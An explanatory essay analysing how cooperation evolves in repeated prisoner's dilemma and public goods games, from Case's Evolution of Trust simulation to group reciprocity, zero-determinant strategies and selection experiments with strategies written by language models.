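In Case's game, two players stand at a machine. Putting in a coin costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If both put in a coin, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. Case calls defecting "cheating" and tit-for-tat "Copycat". According to *Lecture 17*, McBurney's class notes on the game, a match lasts ten rounds.

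The table lists the original five characters and the score each gets if it plays one match against each of the others. Detective's opening moves are those in a version of the game by the engineering firm BlockScience.

| Character | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | Cooperate, then copy the other player's last move | 57 |
| Grudger | Cooperate until the other player cheats, then always cheat | 46 |
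| Always Cheat | Cheat every round | 45 |
| Detective | Cooperate, cheat, cooperate, cooperate; then play Copycat if the other player has cheated, otherwise Always Cheat | 45 |
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate every round | 29 |

Copycat's lead depends on the length of the match. With six rounds, Copycat and Always Cheat tie at 33 points, and with five or fewer, Always Cheat wins.

The game then adds selection. After everyone plays everyone else, copies of the five highest-scoring players replace the five lowest-scoring ones. Only rank matters, so a player one coin ahead benefits as much as one a hundred coins ahead. Suppose 15 of 25 players always cooperate, 5 always cheat and 5 are Copycats. The table gives the number of each, with each player's total score in brackets.

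| Tournament | Always Cooperate | Always Cheat | Copycat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 (330) | 5 (465) | 5 (375) |
| 2 | 10 (180) | 10 (315) | 5 (270) |
| 3 | 5 (30) | 15 (165) | 5 (165) |
| 4 | 0 | 20 (15) | 5 (60) |
| 5 | 0 | 15 (30) | 10 (165) |

In the third tournament Copycat and Always Cheat tie for the top score, and the table is calculated as if the cheaters win every tie. Even so, the cheaters run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit, and after the seventh tournament only Copycats remain.

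Case attributes Always Cheat's downfall to its exploitativeness, but that is only part of the reason. There also have to be enough Copycats left to do well from playing each other. If matches last four rounds instead of ten, the same population again reaches 20 cheaters and 5 Copycats, and the cheaters have again eliminated the players they exploited. However, each cheater then scores 15 and each Copycat 12, so the cheaters take over completely.

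### The tipping point

To find how many Copycats are enough, suppose a share x of a large population plays Copycat, the rest always cheat, and each match lasts n rounds.

- Two Copycats earn 2n each.
- A Copycat loses 1 to a cheater in the first round, and neither gets anything after that. The cheater earns 3.
- Two cheaters earn 0.

A Copycat therefore averages 2nx − (1 − x), and a cheater averages 3x. Copycat earns more when

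x > 1 ÷ (2n − 2)

The requirement is higher in a population of 25, because a Copycat can't play itself and so meets one fewer Copycat than a cheater does.

| Rounds per match | Share of Copycats needed in a large population | Copycats needed among 25 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 1/2 | 15 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/18 | 3 |

With a single round, a Copycat always earns one coin less than a cheater would, whatever the mix of players. The first few extra rounds make the most difference. Going from two rounds to five cuts the required share of Copycats from a half to an eighth, while going from five to ten lowers it only to an eighteenth.

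The reward for mutual cooperation affects the required share in the same way as the number of rounds. If the reward is R instead of 2, the required share is 1 ÷ (nR − 2), so halving the reward has the same effect as halving the length of the match. Moore (2017) describes how changing the payoffs can make Always Cheat win in Case's simulation. A small change is enough if the starting numbers are close to the tipping point. If the 25-player example starts with 6 cheaters and 4 Copycats, Copycat wins with a reward of 2, but Always Cheat wins with a reward of 1.

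### What errors do to tit-for-tat

Suppose two Copycats are cooperating and one cheats by accident. The other cheats in the next round, the first cheats in the round after that, and they keep alternating until there is another error. Meanwhile, each averages 1 coin a round instead of 2. With Axelrod's payoffs, each loses only half a point a round. A second error can either restore cooperation or leave both players cheating.

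A Copycat's move in round t is really the opening move passed back and forth between the players, with a chance ε of being flipped each time. It therefore cooperates in that round with probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^t) ÷ 2

When two Copycats play each other and sometimes make errors, the chance that either cooperates in a given round falls towards one half as the match goes on. In a long enough match, they do no better than two players who choose each move by tossing a coin, however rare the errors are. In a ten-round match, a 5 per cent error rate cuts their average earnings from 20 coins each to about 16.

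Errors also raise the tipping point. With ten rounds and no errors, Copycat needs to be about 6 per cent of a large population to out-earn Always Cheat. It needs to be about 11 per cent if each move has a 5 per cent chance of being flipped, 41 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent, and 87 per cent if it is 30 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, every move is random, so all the strategies behave the same way.

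Something similar had already happened in Axelrod's first tournament, where Joss's program played tit-for-tat but sometimes defected at random when tit-for-tat would have cooperated. One such defection set off alternating retaliation, and another turned it into permanent mutual defection, since neither program would then cooperate first. Tit-for-tat scored 225 points in its 200 rounds against Joss, barely more than the 200 it would have earned if both had always defected.

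Three other strategies handle errors better. Tit-for-two-tats, which Case calls Copykitten, cheats only after the other player has cheated twice in a row, so it doesn't retaliate after a single error. At a 5 per cent error rate, two Copykittens earn about 19 coins each in a ten-round match. Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with a fixed probability. If it forgives one in three, a pair retaliates two more times on average before returning to cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift, called Simpleton in the game, switches its move whenever the other player has cheated. After an error, two Simpletons both cheat in the next round and then return to cooperation.

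Forgiveness makes a strategy easier to exploit. The last column of the table uses the same calculation as before for ten-round matches without errors.

| Strategy | After one error between two copies | Share needed to out-earn Always Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | They take turns cheating until another error | 1/18 |
| Copykitten | They carry on cooperating | 1/8 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | They take turns cheating until one forgives | 1/3 |
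| Simpleton | They both cheat once, then cooperate | 1/2 |

Simpleton does so badly because it cooperates with a cheater every other round. Copykitten never retaliates against a player who cheats every other round, so that player averages 2.5 coins a round and Copykitten averages 0.5. How often generous tit-for-tat forgives can be tuned to the payoffs. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who cheats once gains 1 coin in that round, but loses 3 in the next if they cooperate while generous tit-for-tat retaliates. In a long match, occasional cheating therefore pays if generous tit-for-tat forgives more than two-thirds of the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is one-third.

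Which of these strategies wins also depends on the rest of the population. McBurney describes a run of Case's simulation in which players sometimes made mistakes and most of them were Always Cooperates. Simpleton won because, after cheating an Always Cooperate by accident, it kept cheating when the other player didn't retaliate. When Always Cheats replaced the Always Cooperates, Copykitten won.

When Knight and colleagues added a 1 per cent error rate to Axelrod's second tournament, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat no longer came first. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have built in more forgiveness if they had known there would be errors. Still, some of the more elaborate entries were better suited to errors than to the tournament they were written for. When the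 full field of 272 strategies played with a 5 per cent error rate, one of the original entries came third.

### Do fair and nice strategies win in the long run?

In the notes to the game, Case argues that the extortion strategies Press and Dyson discovered can exploit a player who adapts but not a population that evolves, because "in the long run, fair & nice strategies still win". Case is right that extortioners do badly in a large population once they start meeting each other, but the general claim about fair and nice strategies is too strong.

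It holds for the original characters with ten rounds, a reward of 2, no errors and enough Copycats. But the simulation has sliders for most of these conditions, and moving them far enough makes the cheaters win. McBurney reports that this happens when the matches are short enough. The calculations above show that it also happens when the reward is low enough or there are too few initial Copycats. Frequent errors can have the same effect by raising the tipping point.

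Simpleton's win among the Always Cooperates is a counterexample even without a victory for Always Cheat. Simpleton starts out nice, but it wins by continuing to take coins from players who never retaliate, which isn't fair. The results of the larger tournaments are also mixed, because the strongest trained strategies cooperate with each other but exploit weaker opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this may explain why the winners in their tournaments were somewhat envious.

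Case's simulation is also a limited guide to the long run. Once only one character is left, the population can't change, because the copies are exact and no new characters appear. García and van Veelen's simulations allowed new strategies to appear, and their populations kept moving between cooperation and defection.

### What the simulation leaves out

A Copycat that always cheats in round ten could quickly undo the Copycats' victory. It earns 21 coins against an ordinary Copycat, where another ordinary Copycat would earn 20. Against a player of its own kind, it also earns one coin more than an ordinary Copycat would. It therefore spreads, and cooperation can then unravel from the last round backward, as in backward induction. Case gives the same argument in the notes and says that players mustn't know which round is the last. The matches in the simulation nevertheless have a fixed length,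 and cooperation survives only because none of the characters counts rounds. Some strategies did count rounds in the tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, and two that defected in the last two rounds finished among the top fifteen when the length was fixed.

The characters don't learn from one match to the next. Detective adjusts to its partner within a match, but it starts every match with the same four moves. An agent that learned could find out which partners never retaliate and cheat only them, but an extortioner could also train it to accept a bad deal. Agents that could read each other's code might cooperate even in a single round. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself earns 2 from each copy and loses nothing to a cheater. But a cheater that can read code could also identify Always Cooperate players before the first move.

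A coalition can win a tournament without a good strategy for playing strangers. Glynatsi and Knight recount that in a 2004 anniversary tournament with more than 220 entries, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised each other and sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's. Three of them took the top three places. In Case's game, a helper that always lets its leader cheat gives the leader 30 coins a match, compared with 20 from mutual cooperation. Selection would soon remove the helpers because they score so badly, and the leaders would then lose the extra coins. This strategy keeps working only if someone adds new helpers, as the owner of many AI agents could.

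Axelrod deliberately excluded reputation, and Case's characters don't have it either. Every Copycat therefore loses a coin to a cheater before learning that its opponent cheats. If Copycats knew who the cheaters were and cheated them from the start, they would lose nothing, and two Copycats in a population would be enough for them to out-earn the cheaters, even in one-round matches. The tipping point exists only because players start each match knowing nothing about each other. If reputations were unreliable, Copycats would again lose some coins to cheaters, and they might also cheat each other by mistake.

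Players in the simulation cannot choose a partner or leave a match. Being able to leave might help cooperators, who could stay with each other and abandon cheaters, but it could also help cheaters. A cheater that moved to a new Copycat after every round would earn 30 coins in ten rounds, while two Copycats who stayed together would earn 20 each.

Every interaction in *The Evolution of Trust* is between two players. Axelrod explicitly makes the same restriction, and assumes that players recognise each other and remember their past dealings. A Copycat can therefore cheat a cheater and go on cooperating with everyone else, which a player in a group game cannot do.

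## Why retaliation works less well in large groups

A member of a group can retaliate only by ceasing to contribute, which reduces every other member's payoff by the same amount. With a multiplier of 2, each of the others loses 2/n points a round in a group of n, which is 0.5 points in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. So if one member of the larger group retaliates against a lone defector, the defector loses about 0.03 points a round, while the 62 members still contributing lose almost 2 points between them.

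Retaliation by one member of a large group is also too weak to deter anyone. In the group of 64, a defector gains 0.97 points a round, so 31 others would have to stop contributing to cancel the gain, compared with one in a group of four. Members who see only the number of contributions also can't tell retaliation from free-riding, so they may retaliate against the retaliator.

### Stable once established, but hard to start

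Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, studied whether a group version of tit-for-tat could evolve. In their model, groups form from a large population and play a repeated dilemma. Some players always defect. Others contribute in the first round, and after that only if enough of the other members contributed in the previous round. Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions for this reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the result as showing that it can evolve only in groups of up to around ten, unless members are very closely related.

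The strictest version of the retaliation strategy contributes only if everyone else did in the last round. When a group of three or more uses it in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a single defection ends cooperation for good, because the members who retaliate then keep retaliating against each other.

Suppose everyone already plays this strategy. Contributing throughout earns 2 points a round, or 2/(1 − δ) in expectation, where δ is the continuation probability. A member who defects gets 3 − 2/n in the first round and 1 in every later round. Contributing does at least as well when

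δ ≥ (n − 2) ÷ (2(n − 1))

The requirement is 0.33 for groups of four and 0.49 for groups of 64, two of the sizes that Willis and colleagues used in their experiments with language-model agents. It never rises above one-half, so group size hardly matters once everyone is a conditional cooperator.

Group size matters a great deal when conditional cooperators are only part of the population. Suppose they make up a share x, everyone else always defects, groups form at random, and δ is 0.95, so that matches last 20 rounds on average. A conditional cooperator can find itself in two kinds of group:

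- If at least one groupmate is a defector, it contributes once and then stops. This earns 1 − 2/n less than defecting from the start.
- If all its groupmates are conditional cooperators, it earns 40 points. Defecting would have earned 3 − 2/n in the first round and 19 in the rest of the match, so it gains 18 + 2/n by contributing.

The chance of the second kind of group is x multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Weighing the gain against the loss, conditional cooperators out-earn defectors when

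x^(n−1) > (1 − 2/n) ÷ 19

The right-hand side is 2.6 per cent for groups of four and 5.1 per cent for groups of 64, so in either case a conditional cooperator can succeed even if it wastes its first contribution most of the time. But it needs three suitable groupmates in a group of four and 63 in a group of 64. If 90 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, all three groupmates are suitable 73 per cent of the time, while all 63 are suitable about 0.13 per cent of the time.

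| Group size | Share needed, matches of 20 rounds | Matches of 100 rounds | Matches of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 73% | 63% |
| 64 | 95% | 93% | 90% |

Longer matches help small groups much more than large ones. In *The Evolution of Trust*, where players meet in pairs, Copycats needed to make up only an eighteenth of the population to outscore cheaters in ten-round matches, because a Copycat who meets a cheater can still cooperate with its next partner. In a group of 64, retaliation against one defector also ends cooperation among the other 63.

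An equilibrium can therefore exist without evolution reaching it. If conditional cooperators start at 50 per cent of a large population divided into groups of 64, selection removes them, even though they would be stable at 100 per cent. Getting them past 95 per cent requires something other than selection on individual payoffs, such as an operator who installs the same strategy on nearly every agent.

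### Tolerating some defectors

One remedy is to keep contributing despite a few defectors. If conditional cooperators in groups of four contribute as long as two of the other three did, the share they need in 20-round matches falls from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. But a lone defector then gets 2.5 points a round for the whole match, while the contributors get 1.5. Defectors therefore never disappear, and the population settles at about 72 per cent conditional cooperators and 28 per cent defectors.

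Tolerance achieves much less in groups of 64. If conditional cooperators tolerate one defector, the share they need falls only from 95 to 94 per cent. If they tolerate three, they earn less than defectors at every share. The threat to stop contributing deters a member only when the group already has exactly as many defectors as the cooperators tolerate, which is rare in randomly formed groups of 64. These groups usually have either more defectors than that, so the first contribution is wasted, or fewer, so another member can defect without consequences.

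Tolerance helps more if conditional cooperators tend to end up in the same groups. Biologists measure this tendency as relatedness, since family members often share a strategy. According to *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016), a rare strategy that needs only a small fraction of the group to cooperate can spread with modest relatedness, while one that needs nearly everyone to cooperate requires high relatedness. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* models human societies more realistically and finds that earlier work was somewhat too pessimistic, but cooperation in its model still evolves only if social groups are small and relatedness is at the high end of what researchers have measured.

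### Mistakes

Large groups also make more mistakes. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of making the wrong move, a group of four gets through a round without error 96 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a group of 64. A strategy that contributes only while everyone else does would break down after about 25 rounds on average in the smaller group and about two rounds in the larger one.

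Once all four members of a small group are defecting, they resume cooperation only if they all contribute by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 100 million rounds. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) rejects the direct group version of tit-for-tat because one mistaken defection sets off a series of wasteful retaliations.

The all-or-none strategy recovers quickly from mistakes. It contributes only after a round in which everyone contributed or everyone defected. If one member defects by mistake, everyone defects in the next round. Because that round is unanimous, everyone contributes again in the round after it. With two players, this strategy is win-stay lose-shift.

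*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) found that all-or-none, which contributes only after rounds in which everyone or no one contributed, or something close to it, evolved in simulated populations of 100. The simulations allowed every deterministic strategy that responds to the number of contributions in the previous round (4,096 strategies in groups of ten). All-or-none players also exploit unconditional cooperators after an error. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift and making it easier for defectors to invade, as they can among tit-for-tat players. When the error rate exceeded about 10 per cent, the successful strategies were more tolerant and also contributed after nearly unanimous rounds.

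Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, reached the same family of strategies by starting instead from three requirements for a good strategy. It should continue mutual cooperation, get a group of its own kind back to cooperation soon after an error, and answer a defection with k rounds of defecting. Only a strategy that contributes when all players made the same choice in each of the last k rounds, or one that behaves in the same way, meets all three.

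They also proved that all-or-none is an equilibrium in groups of any size if matches are very long and k is large enough. The k rounds of lost cooperation must cost a defector at least as much as it gained from defecting. In the public goods game with multiplier r, this means

k ≥ (1 − r/n) ÷ (r − 1)

With a multiplier of 2, one round of retaliation is enough to deter defection in a group of any size. With a multiplier of 1.2, a group of four needs four rounds and a group of 64 needs five.

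The requirements are stricter if matches can end. With a multiplier of 2, a player who defects once against all-or-none gains 1 − 2/n immediately and loses 1 in the next round, if there is one. The table compares all-or-none with the unforgiving strategy. The last two columns give the proportion of rounds in which members intend to contribute in a long match where everyone plays the same strategy and the error rate is 1 per cent.

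| Strategy | Lowest stable δ, group of 4 | Lowest stable δ, group of 64 | Cooperative rounds, group of 4 | Cooperative rounds, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute while everyone else did | 0.33 | 0.49 | Almost none | Almost none |
| All-or-none, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 96% | 53% |
| All-or-none, k = 2 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 92% | 28% |

All-or-none does well in the small group, but members of the large group cooperate only about half the time because nearly half of all rounds contain an error. Retaliating for longer deters defection better, but it also prolongs the loss of cooperation after each error.

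All-or-none also needs a larger share of the population than the unforgiving strategy to become established. In a group of all-or-none players, one player who always defects can exploit the others every other round, because they contribute again after each round of unanimous defection. With 20-round matches and groups of four, all-or-none needs 81 per cent of the population to out-earn always-defect, compared with 30 per cent for the unforgiving strategy. In groups of 64, all-or-none earns less than always-defect whatever its share of the population.

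### Friendly rivals

Other researchers have looked for a strategy that recovers from errors and never lets another member earn more than the member using it. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, call such a strategy a friendly rival. If everyone plays one, nobody can gain by switching. A member who switches can't earn more than the others, and the group can't earn more in total than it does under full cooperation, so the switcher can't earn more than an equal share of that total.

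In one strategy, players keep count of defections. Players who have defected equally often have equal total payoffs in a public goods game. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie are all contributing and Alice defects by mistake. In the next round, Alice contributes while Bob and Charlie defect. All three have then defected once, so they go back to contributing. If the counts get too far apart, or the last round of full cooperation is too long ago to remember, the players defect until they have an opportunity to restore cooperation.

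Memory is essential in groups of three or more. If Bob defects after Charlie has defected, Alice needs to know whether Bob is correcting Charlie's error or attacking the group, and the last few moves may not be enough to tell. In a group of n players, a friendly rival has to remember at least n rounds, and Murase and Baek's strategy remembers 2n − 1. In simulations with three-player groups, it became far more common than the simpler strategies across a wide range of population sizes and payoffs. Murase and Baek also tested it against five million random strategies with equally long memories, and none was more likely to take over its population than a neutral newcomer would be. They have not proved that this holds against every strategy in groups of three or more.

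Murase and Baek write that the social dilemma is solved for any number of players, but their proof assumes that errors are vanishingly rare. At one error per 10,000 moves, their strategy achieved full cooperation 99.7 per cent of the time with three players and 97.8 per cent with four. A group of 64 would have to remember 127 rounds. At a 1 per cent error rate, those rounds would contain about 81 errors on average, but the proof covers at most 63. If such a group collapsed into defection, it could recover only after 63 members contributed by mistake in the same round. Murase and Baek recognise that a realistic error rate may limit group size and suggest that the rules would need changing.

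### Which strategies evolution finds

Repeated games have so many equilibria that we learn little about what will evolve by finding another cooperative one. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) instead estimated how common stable cooperation is. They considered all the strategies that sustain full cooperation among themselves and calculated what fraction could resist every strategy that doesn't. They then did the same for strategies that sustain full defection. As group size increased, the fraction fell for cooperative strategies and rose for defecting ones.

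They found robust cooperative strategies and robust defecting strategies whenever the group was smaller than the whole population. The population therefore kept moving between cooperation and defection, as in García and van Veelen's two-player simulations, but spent less time cooperating as groups grew. A larger population helped cooperation. Cooperation did worst when everyone played in a single game, where only strategies resembling tit-for-tat could sustain it, and errors undermine those strategies.

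Remembering more rounds made cooperation more robust, mainly in small groups, because players could punish occasional defections more effectively. Stewart and Plotkin simulated ten players whose memory length could evolve, with a multiplier of 1.2. When the players met in pairs, longer memories evolved and cooperators replaced the initially dominant defectors. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defectors stayed dominant.

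Pinheiro and colleagues report that all-or-none succeeds whatever the group size, which seems to contradict Stewart and Plotkin, but the two studies set the multiplier differently. Stewart and Plotkin kept it fixed, so each member's share of a contribution shrank as the group grew. Pinheiro and colleagues compared groups of two to ten and raised the multiplier with group size, from 1.7 for pairs to 8.5 for groups of ten. Each member, including the contributor, therefore always received 85 per cent of the amount contributed.

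Either assumption can be realistic. A shared warning about a security flaw is worth as much to each of 64 recipients as to each of four, while spare capacity on a server has to be divided among its users. But cooperation is still hard to start when the multiplier rises with group size. In the earlier calculation for groups of 64, a contributor gets back 85 per cent of each contribution, which means the multiplier is 54.4. Even then, the unforgiving conditional cooperators must make up 87 per cent of the population to out-earn defectors.

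### What one player can still enforce

Zero-determinant strategies, such as extortion, also exist in group games, but they give a player less power there. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) shows that a player in a group of any size can guarantee that its long-run payoff equals the average of the others'.

In a public goods game, a player using proportional tit-for-tat contributes with a probability equal to the share of other members who contributed in the last round. If 40 per cent of them did, it contributes with a 40 per cent chance. Over a long match it contributes as often as the others do on average. Since members' payoffs differ only because of how often they contributed, it also earns the others' average payoff.

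This kind of fairness does little to protect cooperation in a large group. Suppose one member always defects and the rest play proportional tit-for-tat. Each of the others becomes a third less likely to contribute every round in a group of four, but only 1.6 per cent less likely in a group of 64. With a multiplier of 2 and matches that last 20 rounds on average, the defector earns about 24 points in the small group and 50 in the large one, compared with the 40 it would earn in either by always contributing. In the larger group, always defecting stops being the better choice only when matches last 62 rounds or more on average.

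Extortion also becomes weaker in larger groups. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner can make its own gain over mutual defection any multiple of its partner's gain. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the highest multiple of the others' average gain that one player can enforce is 2(n − 1)/(n − 2), which is 3 in a group of four and 2.03 in a group of 64. A player who always defects already gets this multiple. An extortioner can demand a smaller multiple and sometimes contribute, so that the other members would do best as a group by always contributing. But each of them can still leave the contributing to the others, so they face another social dilemma among themselves.

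In larger groups, one player can no longer fix what the others earn. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014) found in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* that a player can do this only if the group or the multiplier is small. By Hilbe and colleagues' formula, the group can have at most 2r/(r − 1) members, where r is the multiplier. That limit is four members with a multiplier of 2 and twelve with a multiplier of 1.2.

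### What alliances regain

Players can recover much of this control by agreeing on a joint zero-determinant strategy. The table uses Hilbe and colleagues' formulas with a multiplier of 2.

| What the allies enforce | Allies needed in a group of 4 | Allies needed in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average payoff equals a chosen value | 1 | 22 |
| Extortion without an upper limit | 2 | 32 |

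Someone who runs a third of the agents in a large group could therefore determine what the others earn on average, whatever they do. But this depends on the game. In a volunteer's dilemma, where one contribution is enough to benefit everyone, even a large alliance can extort the others only to a limited extent.

An alliance can also use its control to help outsiders. Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of seven with a multiplier of 3, where allies played against outsiders with random strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the biggest advantage over outsiders, but once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most by being generous and taking the larger share of any loss. Fair and extortionate allies retaliate when an outsider defects, which also harms their own allies. Hilbe and colleagues also show that once enough members are generous, the remaining members do best by being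 generous too.

Without an existing alliance, generosity does poorly in large groups. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, tested generous players, acting individually, against unconditional defectors. In groups of two, three and five, generosity won if the population was large enough. In groups of ten, it lost in every population size they tried, from 10 to 1,000, even though they raised the multiplier in proportion to group size. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, cite earlier work finding that large-scale cooperation depends on alliances. They also find that when a match may end after any round, a player can enforce a given relation between its own payoff and the others' only if another round is likely enough.

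Another approach is to add a second game in which members can retaliate against particular people. In an experiment by Hauser and colleagues, groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round everyone also played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. Defecting against a neighbour harmed only that neighbour, so players could punish a free-rider without reducing their own contributions to the group.

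## Selection experiments with language-model agents

Language models can write strategies as well as play them. When a model writes a strategy, selection also acts on the user's instructions. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write strategies with different attitudes and observed which attitude took over a small population.

### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents

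The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three kinds of prompt. The Default prompt described the game directly. The Refine prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy. The Prose prompt described a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, without mentioning game theory. The model then adapted its plan to the game. In one early Prose scenario, academics could hide findings from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

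Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of attitude and prompt, and ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into Python. Selection then worked on a population of twelve agents:

1. Every agent has an attitude. Before each match it draws one of the 25 strategies with that attitude at random.
2. Everyone plays everyone else for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
3. One agent, picked with probability proportional to its total payoff, passes its attitude to another agent picked at random.
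4. This repeats until all twelve agents have the same attitude.

Some runs began with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other kinds. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped.

If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each of the twelve agents would have an equal chance of having its attitude take over. Aggression would therefore take over in 33 per cent of runs that start with equal numbers of each attitude, and in 67 per cent of runs that start with an aggressive majority.

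From an equal start without noise, aggressive agents took over in only 4 to 19 per cent of runs, although they often won their matches. Under the Default prompt, for example, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.26 points a round against neutral ones, which averaged 1.55. But two neutral strategies averaged 2.99 each when they met, so neutral agents had higher totals.

### Four newer models, compared with chance

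Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and increased the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over across the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

| Start | Noise | Expected by chance | Lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
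| Equal | None | 33% | 2–27% | 13% |
| Equal | 10% | 33% | 14–40% | 29% |
| Aggressive majority | None | 67% | 12–65% | 42% |
| Aggressive majority | 10% | 67% | 52–77% | 65% |

Chance alone would produce 67 per cent in the last row, so high figures there are not necessarily alarming. Three of the twelve combinations were above that level: Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prose (77 per cent) and Refine (73 per cent), and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose (70 per cent), though the last is within sampling error of chance. Five combinations were clearly below chance, and the rest were too close to chance to tell apart from it. So when most agents start out aggressive and moves are noisy, selection has little effect on aggression on average.

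Noise moved the averages towards chance from both starting points. The same happens in a population containing only tit-for-tat and always-defect players. Without noise, in a population of eight defectors and four tit-for-tat players, each tit-for-tat player earns 54 per cent more than a defector and is 54 per cent more likely to be copied. With 10 per cent noise, retaliation between tit-for-tat players cuts that advantage to 6 per cent, and the outcome depends much more on luck.

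This simple population also predicts some of the results closely. The first row below shows exact calculations for twelve agents when a third or two-thirds are defectors.

| Takeovers by the aggressive side | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect against tit-for-tat | 1% | 20% | 17% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default prompt | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |

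Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a "cooperative bias" persists in newer models. Aggressive agents are at a disadvantage when there is no noise, but for GPT-5.4 Mini the disadvantage is about as large as reciprocity alone would produce in 1,000-round matches. The experiment also measures how well each kind of strategy does against the others, not whether the models choose to cooperate, since a third or more of the agents had instructions to be aggressive.

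Cooperative agents won more runs than either other kind in ten of twelve combinations. This headline figure is less informative than it seems, because neutral strategies behave almost exactly like cooperative ones. If aggressive agents win 2 per cent of runs and the other two kinds are equally good, each will win about 49 per cent, and which of them comes first will be down to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, neutral agents finished ahead of cooperative ones by 4 runs in 500.

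The disadvantage also depends on how well a model writes aggressive strategies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 refined its strategies, aggressive takeovers rose from 2 to 23 per cent with an equal start and no noise. With an aggressive majority at the start, they rose from 12 to 59 per cent. In 2025, Willis and colleagues had found that refinement improved aggressive strategies and warned that it could be dangerous. However, Claude's aggressive strategies cooperate much more after refinement. Two of them average 2.43 points a round against each other, up from 1.00 before refinement, where full cooperation would earn 3. The takeover rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because refinement made aggressive takeovers more likely but much less harmful.

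### Differences between laboratories

In this extension, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences between companies could partly come from how well the models coded. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) avoided this by having GPT-5.4 Mini code every strategy from four Chinese models.

With the Default prompt, an equal start and no noise, aggressive agents took over in 9 per cent of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max. These four Chinese models averaged 5 per cent, as did the four Western models, which ranged from 2 to 14 per cent. A buyer can therefore predict very little about this result from a model's country of origin, and somewhat more from its laboratory.

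To check the effect of the coding, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode a tenth of the strategies. Aggressive takeover rates under the Default prompt changed by at most 4 percentage points. But the order of cooperative and neutral agents changed in five of the twelve combinations of laboratory and prompt, so that cooperative agents came first in nine combinations instead of six. This is another reason to give little weight to the count of ten for the Western models.

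The paper groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to aggressive takeover. This fits the results without noise, where Qwen's Default strategies average exactly what tit-for-tat and always-defect would, and their takeover rates of 1 and 19 per cent nearly match the calculation above. But with noise, aggressive agents took over in 44 per cent of Qwen's runs from an equal start and 77 per cent from an aggressive majority. Against tit-for-tat, they would have taken over in only 17 and 54 per cent. Qwen's cooperative and neutral programs evidently handle errors much worse than tit-for-tat does, which an operator would miss by testing them only in error-free games.

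### Hundreds of users copying higher earners

In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user gave the assistant either a Collective instruction, to put the group first, or a Selfish one. The assistants used the strategy programs described earlier and played the public goods, threshold and common-pool resource games for 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64.

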